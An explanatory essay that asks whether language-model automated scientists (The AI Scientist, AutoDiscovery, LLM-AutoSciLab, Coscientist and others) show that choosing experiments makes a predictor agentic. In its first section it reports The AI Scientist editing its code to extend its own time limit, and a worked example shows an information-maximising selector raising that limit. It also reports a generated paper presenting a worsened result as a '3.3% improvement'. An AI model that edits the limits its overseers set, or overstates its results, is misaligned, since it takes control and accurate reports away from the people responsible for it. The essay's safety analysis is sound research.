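# Language-model automated scientists as evidence that choosing experiments makes a system agentic

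## Why automated scientists bear on whether a predictor can stay free of goals

An automated scientist is a computer system that does research with little or no human help. In the systems built between 2023 and 2025, a language model (the kind of program that produces ChatGPT's text) proposes an experiment, other software runs it, and the model revises its plan based on the result. These systems bear on a general question in AI safety, which is whether letting a system that only predicts choose experiments turns it into an agent, something that acts to bring about outcomes it prefers.

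At least one design for safe AI depends on whether a predictor can stay free of goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a very capable system with almost any kind of goal would be dangerous, because staying switched on and gaining power help with almost any goal. The paper instead proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model takes in observations and generates theories to explain them, giving more weight to theories that fit the data well and are short to state. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the weighted theories. It keeps no memory between queries, and its training is meant to keep it from acquiring preferences about the state of the world. People would use it to speed up research, to screen actions that other AI systems propose,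 and to study whether anyone can build still more capable systems safely. The paper suggests it could even help pick experiments for humans to carry out.

The inference machine is a predictor in that it outputs probabilities or likely continuations, and nobody builds it to bring about any outcome. No finished one is available to study yet. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) still specified one of the machine's main stages as a list of requirements, without a completed algorithm. Language models also start out as predictors, and many of them already exist.

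### From predicting text to taking actions

Developers first train a language model on a large amount of existing text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The usual notation is $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$, where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The penalty at each position is $-\log p$ for the token that actually came next. It is about 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty. To produce new text, a program repeatedly draws a token from the model's probabilities and adds it to the end.

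This penalty does not depend on what happens after somebody reads the output. The text already exists, and the only way to lower the penalty is to match it better. Bengio and colleagues therefore say in the 2025 paper that a model with only this training is not goal-directed. A model of human text does not favor some outcomes over others the way a chess program favors winning over losing.

The same authors raise a complication. People wrote most of the training text, and people have goals. A good model that continues a schemer's diary will fill it with schemes. Its output can then serve a goal even though the training penalty never favoured one outcome in the world over another. If a program carries out what the text describes, it may not matter much whose goal it was.

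A model fresh from this training is also awkward to use. Given a question, it may well continue with five more, since lists of questions are common on the internet. So developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they show it examples of an instruction followed by a good response, usually with the same penalty as before. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the output receives a score, and training shifts the weights towards outputs with a higher expected score. The score may come from human raters who compare answers, or from a test that code passes or fails.

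This matters for the question of goals because training now rewards the model's output for what it achieves, such as pleasing a rater or passing a test. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues treats such training as a pressure towards outputs that steer the world in directions nobody specified. For their own predictor, they propose what they call consequence-invariant training. The predictor may learn to forecast what its answers would cause, but training must never reward it for causing one outcome rather than another.

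Even a tuned model only emits text. The scaffold, an ordinary program around the model, turns that text into action. In a research system, the scaffold sends the model a description of the task and the current code, writes the model's proposed changes into a file, runs the file, and copies the output (a table of results or an error message) into the next prompt. The text has then led to a changed file and some hours of computing. The scaffold can also supply a goal. Bengio and colleagues point out that a program can state a goal in the prompt at every step, and even an untuned model will then produce roughly what a person with that goal would have written.

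### One small loop, taken apart

Suppose a researcher is looking for the best learning rate for a small neural network that sorts pictures of handwritten digits. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. If it is too low, the network learns little before training ends, and if it is too high, the weights overshoot and the errors go up. No simple formula gives the best value in advance, so people try several. Two runs are already on record. A rate of 0.001 left the network with 9% errors, and at 0.1 the training failed altogether.

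A predictor can be given this record and asked whether a rate of 0.01 would bring the errors below 5%. It returns a probability, such as 0.7, and stops without starting a training run.

Something still has to choose which rate to try next, and we call it the *experiment selector*. It can be the researcher herself, or a few lines of code that query the predictor about twenty candidate rates and pick the one with the highest probability. It can also be a language model, which writes that the next run should use 0.01 and so acts as both selector and predictor.

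The *harness* is the part of the scaffold that launches the run and enforces limits on it. Here it starts the training at the chosen rate, stops it if it takes more than ten minutes, and saves the error figure. The *experiment script* is the file of training code that the language model edits and the harness then runs.

The arrangement becomes a *closed loop* when the result of the run at 0.01 is fed back into the system and affects its next choice, without a human choosing in between. Automation alone doesn't close the loop. If the researcher lists twenty rates in the evening and the harness runs them overnight, no result affects what runs next. If she reads each prediction and enters the next rate herself, a human is still making the choice.

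Either kind of automatic selector can close the loop, but looking for a goal is quite different in each case. When the selector is the few lines of code, the aim is in the line that takes the highest probability, where anyone can read or change it. The system as a whole does reduce the errors, and somebody might call that pursuing a goal, but the predictor inside still answers the same sort of question as before, and it would be odd to say that the predictor had acquired a goal.

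When a language model selects the experiments, the aim is harder to locate. Part of it is in the prompt's instruction to find the best rate, and part may be in the weights, which earlier tuning has shaped. The model's possible outputs also extend far beyond twenty numbers, because it can write any change to the experiment script that the programming language allows. If the ten-minute limit is in a file the model can edit, the model could lengthen it.

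### A test case, and two ways to read it

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released with university partners in August 2024, resembles the version in which a language model selects the experiments. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe how the system starts from a small working machine-learning experiment, plans a series of runs, and replans the next one after each result. It has a text predictor at its core and a closed loop around it, which is roughly the arrangement the safety question is about. It ran on real computers, where people could inspect what it had done.

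Sakana AI reported that in one case, when experiments ran into the time limit, the system tried to change its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. Here, a *limit edit* is a change the system makes to code that restricts how long its experiments may run.

Whether an automated scientist counts as agentic depends on the definition. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, grades research systems by how much of the work they do without people. It classes tools that only predict as non-agentic, and systems that run the whole cycle from hypothesis to revised hypothesis as fully agentic. By that definition, a closed loop like the one in The AI Scientist goes a long way towards making a system agentic, and the limit edit adds nothing. The safety question needs a narrower definition, in which an agentic system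 has goal-directedness, affordances (actions open to it) and the intelligence to use them, each in some degree. A scaffold plainly adds affordances, but evidence is needed to show whether the loop also adds goal-directedness.

On one reading, choosing experiments made the model goal-directed. It had learned to continue text, but once it chose experiments and received their results, it began to work around obstacles to finishing them, including the time limit. If this is right, a Scientist AI that chose experiments would risk becoming goal-directed too. Bengio and colleagues, who designed the Scientist AI, lend this reading some support. They write in their 2025 paper that one could convert their system into an agent by feeding its own outputs and new observations back into the next query, which is very close to a closed loop, and they rule that out for non-agentic use.

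The behaviour may have causes other than choosing experiments. Sakana AI names GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet among the models it used, and the developers of both had tuned them to follow instructions before Sakana AI put them in this loop. The training text also includes many examples of programmers raising the limit after a time-out, so a model may produce the same edit simply because it is a likely continuation after such an error message. Or the edit may have been error repair, a change to code made only to remove a reported error. Many kinds of learning systems get around constraints that people set. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases from machine learning, extends a 2020 collection by Lehman and colleagues on evolutionary computation, where programs improve by variation and selection and no language model is needed. A surprising way around a constraint is therefore weak evidence,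 on its own, that choosing experiments was the cause.

The AI Scientist was a research tool, not a controlled comparison, so it combined the loop, the tuning and the wording of the prompts. To separate their effects, one could run the same model under the same prompts with the loop open, or an untuned model with the loop closed.

The experimental cycle that Lu and colleagues describe does not retrain the model between experiments. The results are added to the next prompt, and the weights stay the same. So if the loop made the predictor agentic, it did so by changing the model's input and what its output could affect. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues exclude training a predictor on the results of its own actions from their safety argument, because it would bring back the pressure towards preferred outcomes that they set out to remove.

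It also matters whether "agentic" describes the predictor or the whole system. The designers of the Scientist AI do not claim that every system built around it would be free of goals. In the 2026 version, they put any agency the system needs into scaffold code that people can inspect, and they state their guarantees for the predictor alone. *AI Safety* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. An agentic scaffold might propose installing a software patch, and a non-agentic predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms before anything happens. The claim that The AI Scientist *as a system* behaved like an agent does not contradict either position. Both would be undermined if the loop gave the predictor itself a goal that nobody wrote into the scaffold and nobody could find by reading it.

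## What it means to choose an experiment

If choosing experiments can turn a predictor into an agent, the most likely reason is that some experiments are far more useful than others. A system that ranks experiments by usefulness has a quantity to maximise, and a time limit may prevent it from running the one it ranks highest. How much pressure this creates to get around the limit depends on what the ranking measures and how well the system ranks.

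### Information gain

The standard measure of uncertainty over a set of hypotheses is Shannon entropy. If hypothesis $h$ has probability $p(h)$, the entropy is $-\sum_h p(h)\log_2 p(h)$, in units of bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, a split of 0.9 to 0.1 has 0.469 bits, and certainty has none. The *information gain* of an experiment is the amount by which we can expect its result to lower the entropy. For an experiment $d$ with possible outcomes $y$,

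$$\mathrm{IG}(d) = H[p(h)] - \sum_y p(y \mid d)\, H[p(h \mid y, d)],$$

where $H$ stands for entropy. The first term is the uncertainty before the experiment. The sum is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, averaged over the outcomes according to how likely each one is. Information theorists call the difference the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome. It is zero when each outcome has the same probability under every hypothesis, because then no result can favour one of them.

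Every input to this formula is a probability, so a predictor such as the Scientist AI could supply them all, and ordinary code could then rank the experiments.

Suppose a long training run has failed, and two explanations are equally likely: the learning rate was too high, or the code that loads the data has a bug. The harness stops every run after two hours. The researcher is considering three experiments.

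- Experiment A repeats the run at a lower rate and takes two hours. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if the rate was to blame and 0.1 if there is a bug.
- Experiment B repeats the run from a different random starting point, also in two hours. It succeeds with probability 0.6 if the rate was to blame and 0.4 if there is a bug.
- Experiment C compares the old loading code with a fresh version at several rates. It settles the question, but it takes four hours.

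Overall, A succeeds half the time. After a success, Bayes' rule gives the rate explanation a probability of 0.9, and after a failure it gives the bug 0.9. Either way, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, so A gains 0.531 bits. By the same calculation, B leaves 0.971 bits and gains 0.029. C would gain the full bit if it finished, but the harness stops it at the two-hour limit whichever explanation is true, so the time-out provides no information.

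| Experiment | Hours | Bits gained | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.531 | 0.266 |
| B | 2 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| C, limit kept | 2 (stopped) | 0 | 0 |
| C, limit raised | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

If the limit is fixed, A is the best choice. If the selector can edit the limit and ignores time, C is best, and the selector edits the limit as a step towards C's larger gain. A selector that maximises bits per hour leaves the limit unchanged and chooses A, which yields 0.266 bits per hour compared with 0.25 for C.

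Ranking options by bits per hour gives only weak protection, however. After one run of A, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain. A second, independent run of A would gain 0.211 bits on average, or 0.106 per hour, while C would gain all 0.469, or 0.117 per hour. A system following the same rule would therefore now pick C and raise the limit. To prevent the edit reliably, a designer has to keep it off the list of options or give it a penalty larger than the value of the information.

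### What to test, how to run it, and when a run counts

Choosing an experiment involves three different choices. A researcher chooses what to test, such as a lower learning rate or a new version of the loading code. She also chooses how to run the test, including the program, the amount of data, and the number of repetitions. Someone must also choose the conditions under which a run counts, including the time limit, the threshold for success, and whether a crashed run may be repeated.

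The formula for information gain is the same whether $d$ stands for a learning rate, a number of repetitions or a longer time limit, and the selector will rank whatever options the designer gives it. Changing the time limit is a choice about the conditions of the experiment, so it matters a good deal which systems let the model change those conditions.

AutoDiscovery, a system from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI, is an example of a design that divides the three choices. It receives a dataset without a research question, proposes hypotheses, and tests them by writing and running analysis code. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) describe in *AutoDiscovery* how an ordinary program passes the work between language models with different instructions. One proposes the experiment, another writes the code, and a third reads the output and can send the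 code back for repair. A reviewer then judges whether the results fit the plan and bear on the hypothesis.

Language models therefore influence all three choices, since the reviewer helps decide whether a run counts. But the program that passes the work along contains the numerical limits, which no model is assigned to set: six attempts at working code, one revision of the experiment, and 500 hypotheses in total.

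### Rules for picking the next experiment

Systems built on language models seldom compute information gain directly. The formula requires a list of hypotheses with probabilities, and a probability for each outcome under each hypothesis, and open-ended research rarely provides either. Designers use substitutes instead, and different substitutes would lead a system to choose quite different experiments.

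The simplest substitute is to ask the language model to rate an idea. In The AI Scientist, the model scores its own proposals for interest, novelty and feasibility. Such scores are easy to produce and apply to any topic, but it isn't clear what they measure. Agarwal and colleagues ran the same search guided by different scores, two of which were the model's own ratings of how interesting and how useful a hypothesis was. People with graduate training in science or engineering then rated the hypotheses each search found. They called 74% interesting when the search had followed the model's interest ratings, and 73% when it had followed its usefulness ratings. Two other scores, neither based on interest, gave 73% and 76%. Selecting for interest hardly increased the share of hypotheses that people found interesting, so this rule seems to do little to constrain the choice of experiment.

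A benchmark metric gives a clearer target. The system tries changes and keeps those that raise a score, such as the share of pictures a network sorts correctly. This can work well for engineering, but the run with the highest expected score may not be the one that provides the most information. Suppose a predictor gives one learning rate a 95% chance of bringing the error rate below 5%, and another a 50% chance. A system seeking the best score would run the first, but its yes-or-no result would provide only 0.29 bits of information because the answer is nearly known already, while the second would provide a full bit. Networks also often improve with more training, so an edit that extends a run's time limit may raise the score without resolving any uncertainty.

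AutoDiscovery's rule uses *Bayesian surprise*, the distance between what an observer believed before seeing some data and what it believes afterwards. The average of this distance over the possible outcomes, calculated before the experiment, equals the information gain. AutoDiscovery computes the distance after the experiment, with the language model as the observer. The program asks the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, runs the experiment, and asks again with the results in the prompt. It turns the counts of "true" answers into two probability distributions and measures the distance between them.

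An experiment earns a reward only if its results move the model's average belief in the hypothesis across 0.5. Suppose the program asks the model ten times before the experiment and ten times after it whether the hypothesis is true, and the model answers "true" eight times before. The method starts with one imaginary vote for each answer, so the average belief is 9/12, or 0.75. If the model answers "true" only once after seeing the results, the method pools all the votes and gets 10/22, or about 0.45, so the hypothesis counts as a surprise. If it answers "true" three times, the pooled figure is 12/22, or about 0.55, and the experiment earns nothing, although most of the later answers were "false".

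A search program uses these rewards to choose which branch of inquiry to extend. It favours branches that have produced many surprises, with a bonus for those it has rarely visited. The language model then proposes the next hypothesis along the chosen branch. Across 21 datasets, with GPT-4o as the model, Agarwal and colleagues found that this search produced 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods with the same number of experiments. About two thirds of these surprises also surprised the human raters. When the search instead used the model's direct answers about whether a hypothesis was surprising, that share was 11%.

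That gap suggests that measuring how a model's answers change works better than asking the model for a verdict. But a faulty analysis can change those answers as easily as a sound one, and the rule measures what is new to the model, which may not be new to science.

LLM-AutoSciLab uses a rule closer to the worked example. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, call it hypothesis-conditioned selection: run the experiment on which the current hypotheses disagree most. A small language model first writes a varied set of candidate laws. A larger one reads a summary of them together with the results so far, and proposes ranges of settings where a test might tell the laws apart. Ordinary code then picks the exact settings. For a possible experiment $x$ it computes

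$$\Delta(x) = \mathrm{Std}\big(\log_{10}\hat f_1(x), \ldots, \log_{10}\hat f_K(x)\big),$$

where $\hat f_k(x)$ is the result that candidate law $k$ predicts and Std is the standard deviation. If two laws predict 10 and 1,000, the score is 1. If they predict 10 and 12, it is about 0.04, and the experiment would be nearly useless for telling them apart. Once repeated fits to resampled data agree closely enough, the system stops looking for disagreement and picks experiments that pin down the numbers in the law it has settled on.

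Disagreement only approximates information gain. The score ignores how probable each law is, so an implausible candidate can make an experiment look more useful than it is. It also ignores measurement noise, which can hide which law is right even when the laws' predictions clearly differ. The main tests of LLM-AutoSciLab avoid this second problem by using simulators without noise.

### Whether language models pick informative experiments

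*BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024) has a language model choose which genes to disturb in each round of an experiment, with the results of earlier rounds in its prompt. The system doesn't use an explicit acquisition function, which is a formula that scores candidate experiments. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it did more than twice as well as a random baseline when choosing combinations of genes.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, and the model had learned a lot of biology from its training text. It may have picked good genes because the literature already links them to the effect under study. Picking genes this way is useful to a biologist, but it doesn't require working out which result would settle an open question.

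*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured information gain itself, in ten simulated settings built from existing scientific models. In one, three hidden sources give off a signal that weakens with distance, and the language model chooses where to take a reading. In another, it chooses when to count a population of peregrine falcons. Because the simulator's equations are known, the researchers could estimate the information gain of any experiment. They compared each model's choices with the best of 100 random experiments and called the shortfall *regret*. A model with zero regret may still have missed the best possible experiment.

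Gandhi and colleagues ran six language models, five times in each setting, with up to ten experiments per run. GPT-4o had the lowest regret. Qwen-32B, an open model, had higher regret even though it predicted well in some settings, so predicting well did not guarantee choosing good experiments. The researchers conclude that all the models struggled both to design experiments and to find the right theory.

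GPT-4o's performance was uneven. Its prediction error was measured on a scale where zero is as good as always guessing the average outcome, and lower is better. For the falcons, when the prompt explained the subject, the error fell from 1.95 to −0.57 after ten experiments. In a setting about whether people prefer a small reward now or a larger one later, the error rose from 0.32 to 0.87. It also rose in three more of the ten settings, although in two of those the difference was within the spread between runs.

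Prediction error depends on both which experiments a system chooses and how it uses the results, so a rise in error does not prove that the choices were bad. Gandhi and colleagues offer explanations that concern both. In some runs the model made a strong assumption, for example that the signal was symmetric around the centre of the map, and kept it as readings came in. A system that works from one fixed assumption has no rival hypothesis to test it against. Letting GPT-4o write statistical models and use them to guide its experiments did not reliably help. Its error on the falcon task after ten experiments was 0.04 with these models, worse than the −0.57 without them.

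Two of the ten settings, on moral dilemmas and judgements of emotion, deserve less weight because a language model helps simulate the human participants. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which combines a language model with Bayesian experiment design, leaves both out of its own tests on the ground that they test the preferences of the model simulating the participants. GPT-4o did poorly on both, but the contrast between the falcons and the delayed rewards does not depend on them.

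Kabra and colleagues compared language models with statistical methods on three sets of tasks. In the first, the method must find laws of physics that have been altered, so reciting the textbook law fails. In the second, it must find the equation for the speed of an enzyme reaction, given seven adjustable conditions, only some of which matter. In the third, it must find which genes switch others on or off. Every method had the same number of experiments on a given task. The table shows how often, in per cent, each method recovered the correct form of the law or the exact gene network, with GPT-4o-mini as the main language model.

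| Method | Physics | Enzymes | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments chosen without regard to results | 24.1 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 24.5 | 5.3 | – |
| Disagreement within a fixed library of laws | 11.1 | 31.6 | – |
| Experiments where predictions are least certain | – | – | 4.4 |
| Language model alone | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model with a code tool | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 67.6 | 35.1 | 31.1 |

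The language model on its own did very badly. On the enzyme tasks it tended to write down a standard textbook equation without testing which of the seven conditions mattered. But its scores of zero make its choices of experiment look worse than they were, because the statistical methods and LLM-AutoSciLab had dedicated software for fitting equations and it did not. The gene tasks also have a finer measure, which combines how many of the true links a method found with how many of its reported links were true. The language model alone scored 50.4 on this measure, well above the 35.6 for random experiments and about level with the 50.1 for choosing the experiments whose outcomes were predicted with least certainty. So its choices may have been reasonable on the gene tasks, even though it never got a whole network right.

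Removing one part of LLM-AutoSciLab at a time gives better evidence about selection. Performance fell substantially on all three sets of tasks without the disagreement rule, which picks the experiments on which the candidate hypotheses disagree most. But the rule depends on having good hypotheses to compare. Using the same rule, the method with a fixed library of laws recovered 78% of the easy enzyme laws, against 56% for LLM-AutoSciLab, but none of the hard ones, of which LLM-AutoSciLab recovered 43%. On the physics tasks, it did worse than a method that chose experiments without looking at the results. The language model seems to contribute mainly new hypotheses, which ordinary code then uses to choose a good experiment.

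The size of LLM-AutoSciLab's lead is uncertain for two reasons. First, according to the appendix by Kabra and colleagues, the notes the system carries between steps can include its error measured against the true law, "when available". The system may also keep an equation as its final answer because it scored well on that measure. A scientist studying an unknown law would not have this information. Second, the paper is inconsistent about how many more experiments the unaided language models would need to match the full system. The main text says 5.2 to 14.4 times as many, while the appendix gives figures as low as 2.75 for the physics tasks and none above 7.4.

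### What weak selection means for the argument

The claim that choosing experiments creates an agent is most persuasive if the selector is a strong optimiser that reliably finds the most valuable experiment and removes whatever prevents it from being run. To change its time limit for the sake of information, a system would have to see which experiment is more informative, recognise that the limit rules that experiment out, and change the limit for that reason. A model that often cannot tell an informative experiment from a poor one is unlikely to manage the first step. So when a model of this generation lengthens its own time limit, that is weak evidence that it was pursuing information.

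A system that chooses experiments poorly could still be pursuing another goal, such as getting a run to finish or getting a better score from it. To do that, it doesn't need to estimate information gain, only to find a number in a file and change it. Language models can be much better at running experiments than at choosing them. Two annotators checked 175 of AutoDiscovery's experiments on one dataset and judged that the code carried out the plan faithfully in 98% of cases. Poor choices about what to test therefore do little to rule out that a system would edit a limit, or that it would have an aim in doing so.

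The systems that select experiments better raise a different problem for the claim. In LLM-AutoSciLab and AutoDiscovery, code outside the language model does much of the optimising. It ranks settings within given bounds, or branches of a search, and cannot choose a larger budget. A system can therefore choose experiments quite effectively while its selection rule gives it no way to edit its limits.

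Neither BoxingGym nor LLM-AutoSciLab tests the trade between information and time that separates A from C. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark ignores resource constraints, and Kabra and colleagues count every experiment as one unit of budget, regardless of what it would require in a laboratory. The measurements also come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and more capable models may well choose experiments better. When Kabra and colleagues tried three sizes of the Qwen3 model in their system, the largest did best on the enzyme and gene tasks. A model that ranked experiments well and could also edit the limits on them would have a reason to raise the limit, a reason the models in these tests mostly lacked the skill to find.

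## How language-model systems closed the experimental loop, 2023 to 2025

Whether a language model can edit the limits on its own experiments depends on how the system around it divides the work. Some systems built between 2023 and 2025 let the model propose the research question and write the code for every experiment. Others gave it a question and a fixed set of experiments to choose from, or left the laboratory work to people.

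### Coscientist

One of the earliest was Coscientist, a chemistry system that Boiko and colleagues (2023) described in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*. A user types in a request, and a central language model plans the work and decides when to use each of four modules, which search the web, search technical documentation, run code and operate laboratory equipment. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the model has only these four modules and that the system's memory does not extend beyond the current experiment. According to the Coscientist preprint's list of contributions, Boiko "assisted and oversaw" the experiments.

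The clearest closed loop in this work is a reaction-optimisation test in the version published in *Nature* in December 2023. The model had to find conditions that give a chemical reaction a high yield, meaning that much of the starting material turns into the intended product. It picked a set of conditions, received the yield, and picked again without a human choosing in between. Chemists had already measured the yields, so a program looked them up and nobody ran new reactions during the test. The model could change nothing about the test except the next set of conditions.

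### The AI Scientist, step by step

The AI Scientist let the model change far more. A person still had to prepare each research area by writing a *template*, which consisted of a small working training program, a plotting script, an outline for the paper and one or two example ideas. Lu and colleagues used three templates. One trained diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise, on simple two-dimensional shapes. Another trained a small language model on text such as the works of Shakespeare. The third was for studying grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to solve new examples long after it has learned its training examples.

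The system first collects ideas. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the system, reports that the prompt describes the language model as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper". So the scaffold supplies an aim before any experiment takes place. For each idea, the model writes a description and a plan for testing it, then scores the idea from 1 to 10 for interest, feasibility and novelty. The ideas go into an archive, which the model sees when it proposes the next one. The model also searches the literature, and the system discards ideas that are too similar to existing work.

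The system was designed to also add reviews of finished papers to the archive, where they would influence later ideas. But in the reported runs, Lu and colleagues generated ideas without waiting for reviews so that they could work on many at once. The results of one project therefore did not influence which question the system studied next, and the closed loop covered only the experiments on a single idea.

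Aider, an open-source coding assistant that uses a language model to edit files, plans and codes the experiments in that loop. Its prompt contains the idea, the results of the original template, and permission to carry out up to five runs or stop early. Aider first lists the experiments it plans to run. For each one, it edits the experiment script, and the harness runs the script with a fixed command for at most two hours. Aider then receives the results, writes notes on them, and revises the plan before editing the script again.

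Whether a run crashes or exceeds the time limit, the harness returns the error to the model in the same way, with a request to fix the code. Aider can then change the script and try again up to four times.

One project illustrates how results can shape the next experiment. Using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system proposed splitting a diffusion model's network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail, with a learned weighting between them. When the early results were poor, it changed the part of the network that sets the weighting, which particularly impressed Lu and colleagues. On a dataset shaped like a dinosaur, the mismatch between generated and real points fell from 0.989 to 0.862. On another dataset it rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the system reported in its finished paper as a "3.3% improvement". Because of a coding mistake, the fine-detail branch also used only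 part of its enlarged input, and Lu and colleagues doubt the paper's explanation of why the method helped.

After the experiments, Aider edits the plotting script and fills in the paper section by section from its notes. The system searches for papers to cite and sends any errors in the typesetting code back to Aider to fix.

Finally, a reviewer built on GPT-4o reads the text and scores it. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, a machine-learning conference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 65%. Random decisions would score 50%, and human reviewers scored 66% in an experiment at a different conference. The automated reviewer was more lenient than the humans. It would have accepted 31% of the papers that had been rejected, compared with 17% for the humans.

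### Completion rates and costs

Lu and colleagues ran each template with four language models, with about fifty ideas per run. A run took around 12 hours on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. The table below shows each model's totals across the three templates and its approximate cost per finished paper.

| Language model | Ideas | Passed novelty check | Got through experiments | Finished papers | Total cost (US dollars) | Cost per paper |
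|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 | 750 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 | 900 | 20 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 | 30 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 | 360 | 5 |

Of 616 ideas, 317 got through their experiments and 290 became papers. With GPT-4o, 24 projects failed at the writing stage because the model often produced typesetting code that would not compile. Those failures raised its cost to about 20 dollars a paper, whereas Lu and colleagues give a figure of less than 15 for the system. DeepSeek Coder was by far the cheapest and finished the most papers, but many were missing sections or results.

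Completing the experiments means only that the code ran to the end. The automated reviewer's average scores for the different models and templates ranged from 2.00 to 4.05, while the average accepted paper at NeurIPS, a large conference, scores about 6. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the diffusion template produced a paper that reached 6. Lu and colleagues compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not fully understand why it works. They advised treating the papers as hints of promising ideas rather than taking the findings at face value.

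### Version 2 and the workshop paper

Version 2 removed the need for a template. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), version 1 needed a new one for every topic, and its experiments were often short-sighted because each edit built directly on the last. In version 2, the language model starts from a broad theme, writes a proposal much like a grant application, and then writes the first experiment script itself. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026), a comparison of several such systems, classifies version 1 as a linear pipeline and version 2 as a tree search.

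The experiments go through four stages. The first produces a working prototype, the second tunes settings such as the learning rate, and the third carries out the main research plan. The fourth runs ablations, which remove or change one part of a method to find out how much it contributes.

Within each stage, the system builds a tree of experiments. Each node holds an experiment script, its results, any error, and comments on its figures from a model that can read images. The scaffold picks several nodes at a time and has a language model write a new plan and new code for each. With a fixed probability, it picks a failed node for the model to repair. Otherwise, a language model compares the working nodes by their scores, how their training progressed and the quality of their plots, and picks the most promising. The experiment selector therefore combines ordinary code, which decides how often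 to repair or improve, with language models, which choose among the candidates.

When a stage ends, a language model chooses the best node as the starting point for the next stage. The first stage ends when a prototype runs. According to the methods section in Yamada and colleagues (2026), the second ends when training has settled and the code works on at least two datasets. Their supplement gives another rule, under which the code must beat a baseline on measures that the language model defined. If the system follows that rule, the model has some influence over when the second stage ends. The third and fourth stages end when the computing budget runs out.

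Version 2 limits each experiment to an hour. But if the runs in the third stage finish well before their allotted time, the system suggests making the experiments more complex. A longer run can therefore result from a rule the designers wrote, and should not be read as a sign that the model wants more time.

To test version 2's output on human reviewers, the developers submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative and unexpected findings. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The developers then withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference.

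The successful paper tested a way to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, using made-up arithmetic problems. The method, which penalises large changes between the network's successive internal representations, did not help. When the developers checked the code afterwards, they found about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could seriously affect the results. They also found that one figure contradicted a claim in the text. The reviewers had recommended acceptance and raised neither problem in the comments the developers published.

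People selected the paper but did not edit it. The system had produced about forty ideas, half of them after the developers changed the prompt to ask for more practical topics. The developers chose three, ran the whole process several times on each, and submitted the best paper from each set. Yamada and colleagues (2025) argue that this was not an intervention in the science, because the same papers would have existed without the selection. They are right about how the papers came into being, but the selected papers don't show how often the system produces work of this standard, which the developers said they had not tried to measure. According to their 2026 account, the developers also checked whether the code correctly implemented the idea, which the system could not be relied on to do itself.

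The selection matters less to the question of agency, because no human chose the next experiment within a run. The loop in version 2 was closed and ran much longer than the five experiments of version 1.

### CodeScientist, and two systems that relied on human laboratories

CodeScientist, from the Allen Institute for AI, left the choice of question to a person. In *CODESCIENTIST*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) had a language model combine randomly chosen pairs of papers from a set of 57, most of them about AI agents and simulated environments. They also gave the model summaries of tested pieces of code so that it would propose experiments the system could build. The model produced about 2,000 ideas. A specialist in the field picked 50 that looked workable and different from one another, and added a short comment to each.

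The system made five separate attempts at each idea, or 250 in all. In each attempt, the language model wrote the code, a sandbox (which isolates the code from the rest of the computer) ran it, and the model read the output and error messages. The model then judged whether the experiment had finished successfully and followed the plan. If not, it changed the code and the sandbox ran it again. The model began with a small pilot and moved on to the full experiment once the pilot seemed to work.

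Each attempt is limited to 25 rounds of debugging, 10 dollars and six hours, and each round to 90 minutes. A program outside the experiment's code intercepts calls to paid language models and enforces their cost limits. Attempts averaged 15.8 rounds, 4.23 dollars and 131 minutes.

CodeScientist closes the loop, but its model has fewer choices to make than the one in The AI Scientist. The plan is already settled, and most of the feedback to the model is about whether the code carries it out. Each of the five attempts runs without information from the others, and a final step only checks whether their results agree.

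The system flagged 19 of the 50 ideas as having produced something interesting. Jansen and colleagues had outside researchers review these findings, then read the code and tried to replicate the results. They judged 6 to be at least minimally sound and new. At the average cost per attempt, each of the six cost about 176 dollars, excluding human work. The specialist's comments seem to have helped, since removing them cut the number of sound and new findings by about a third.

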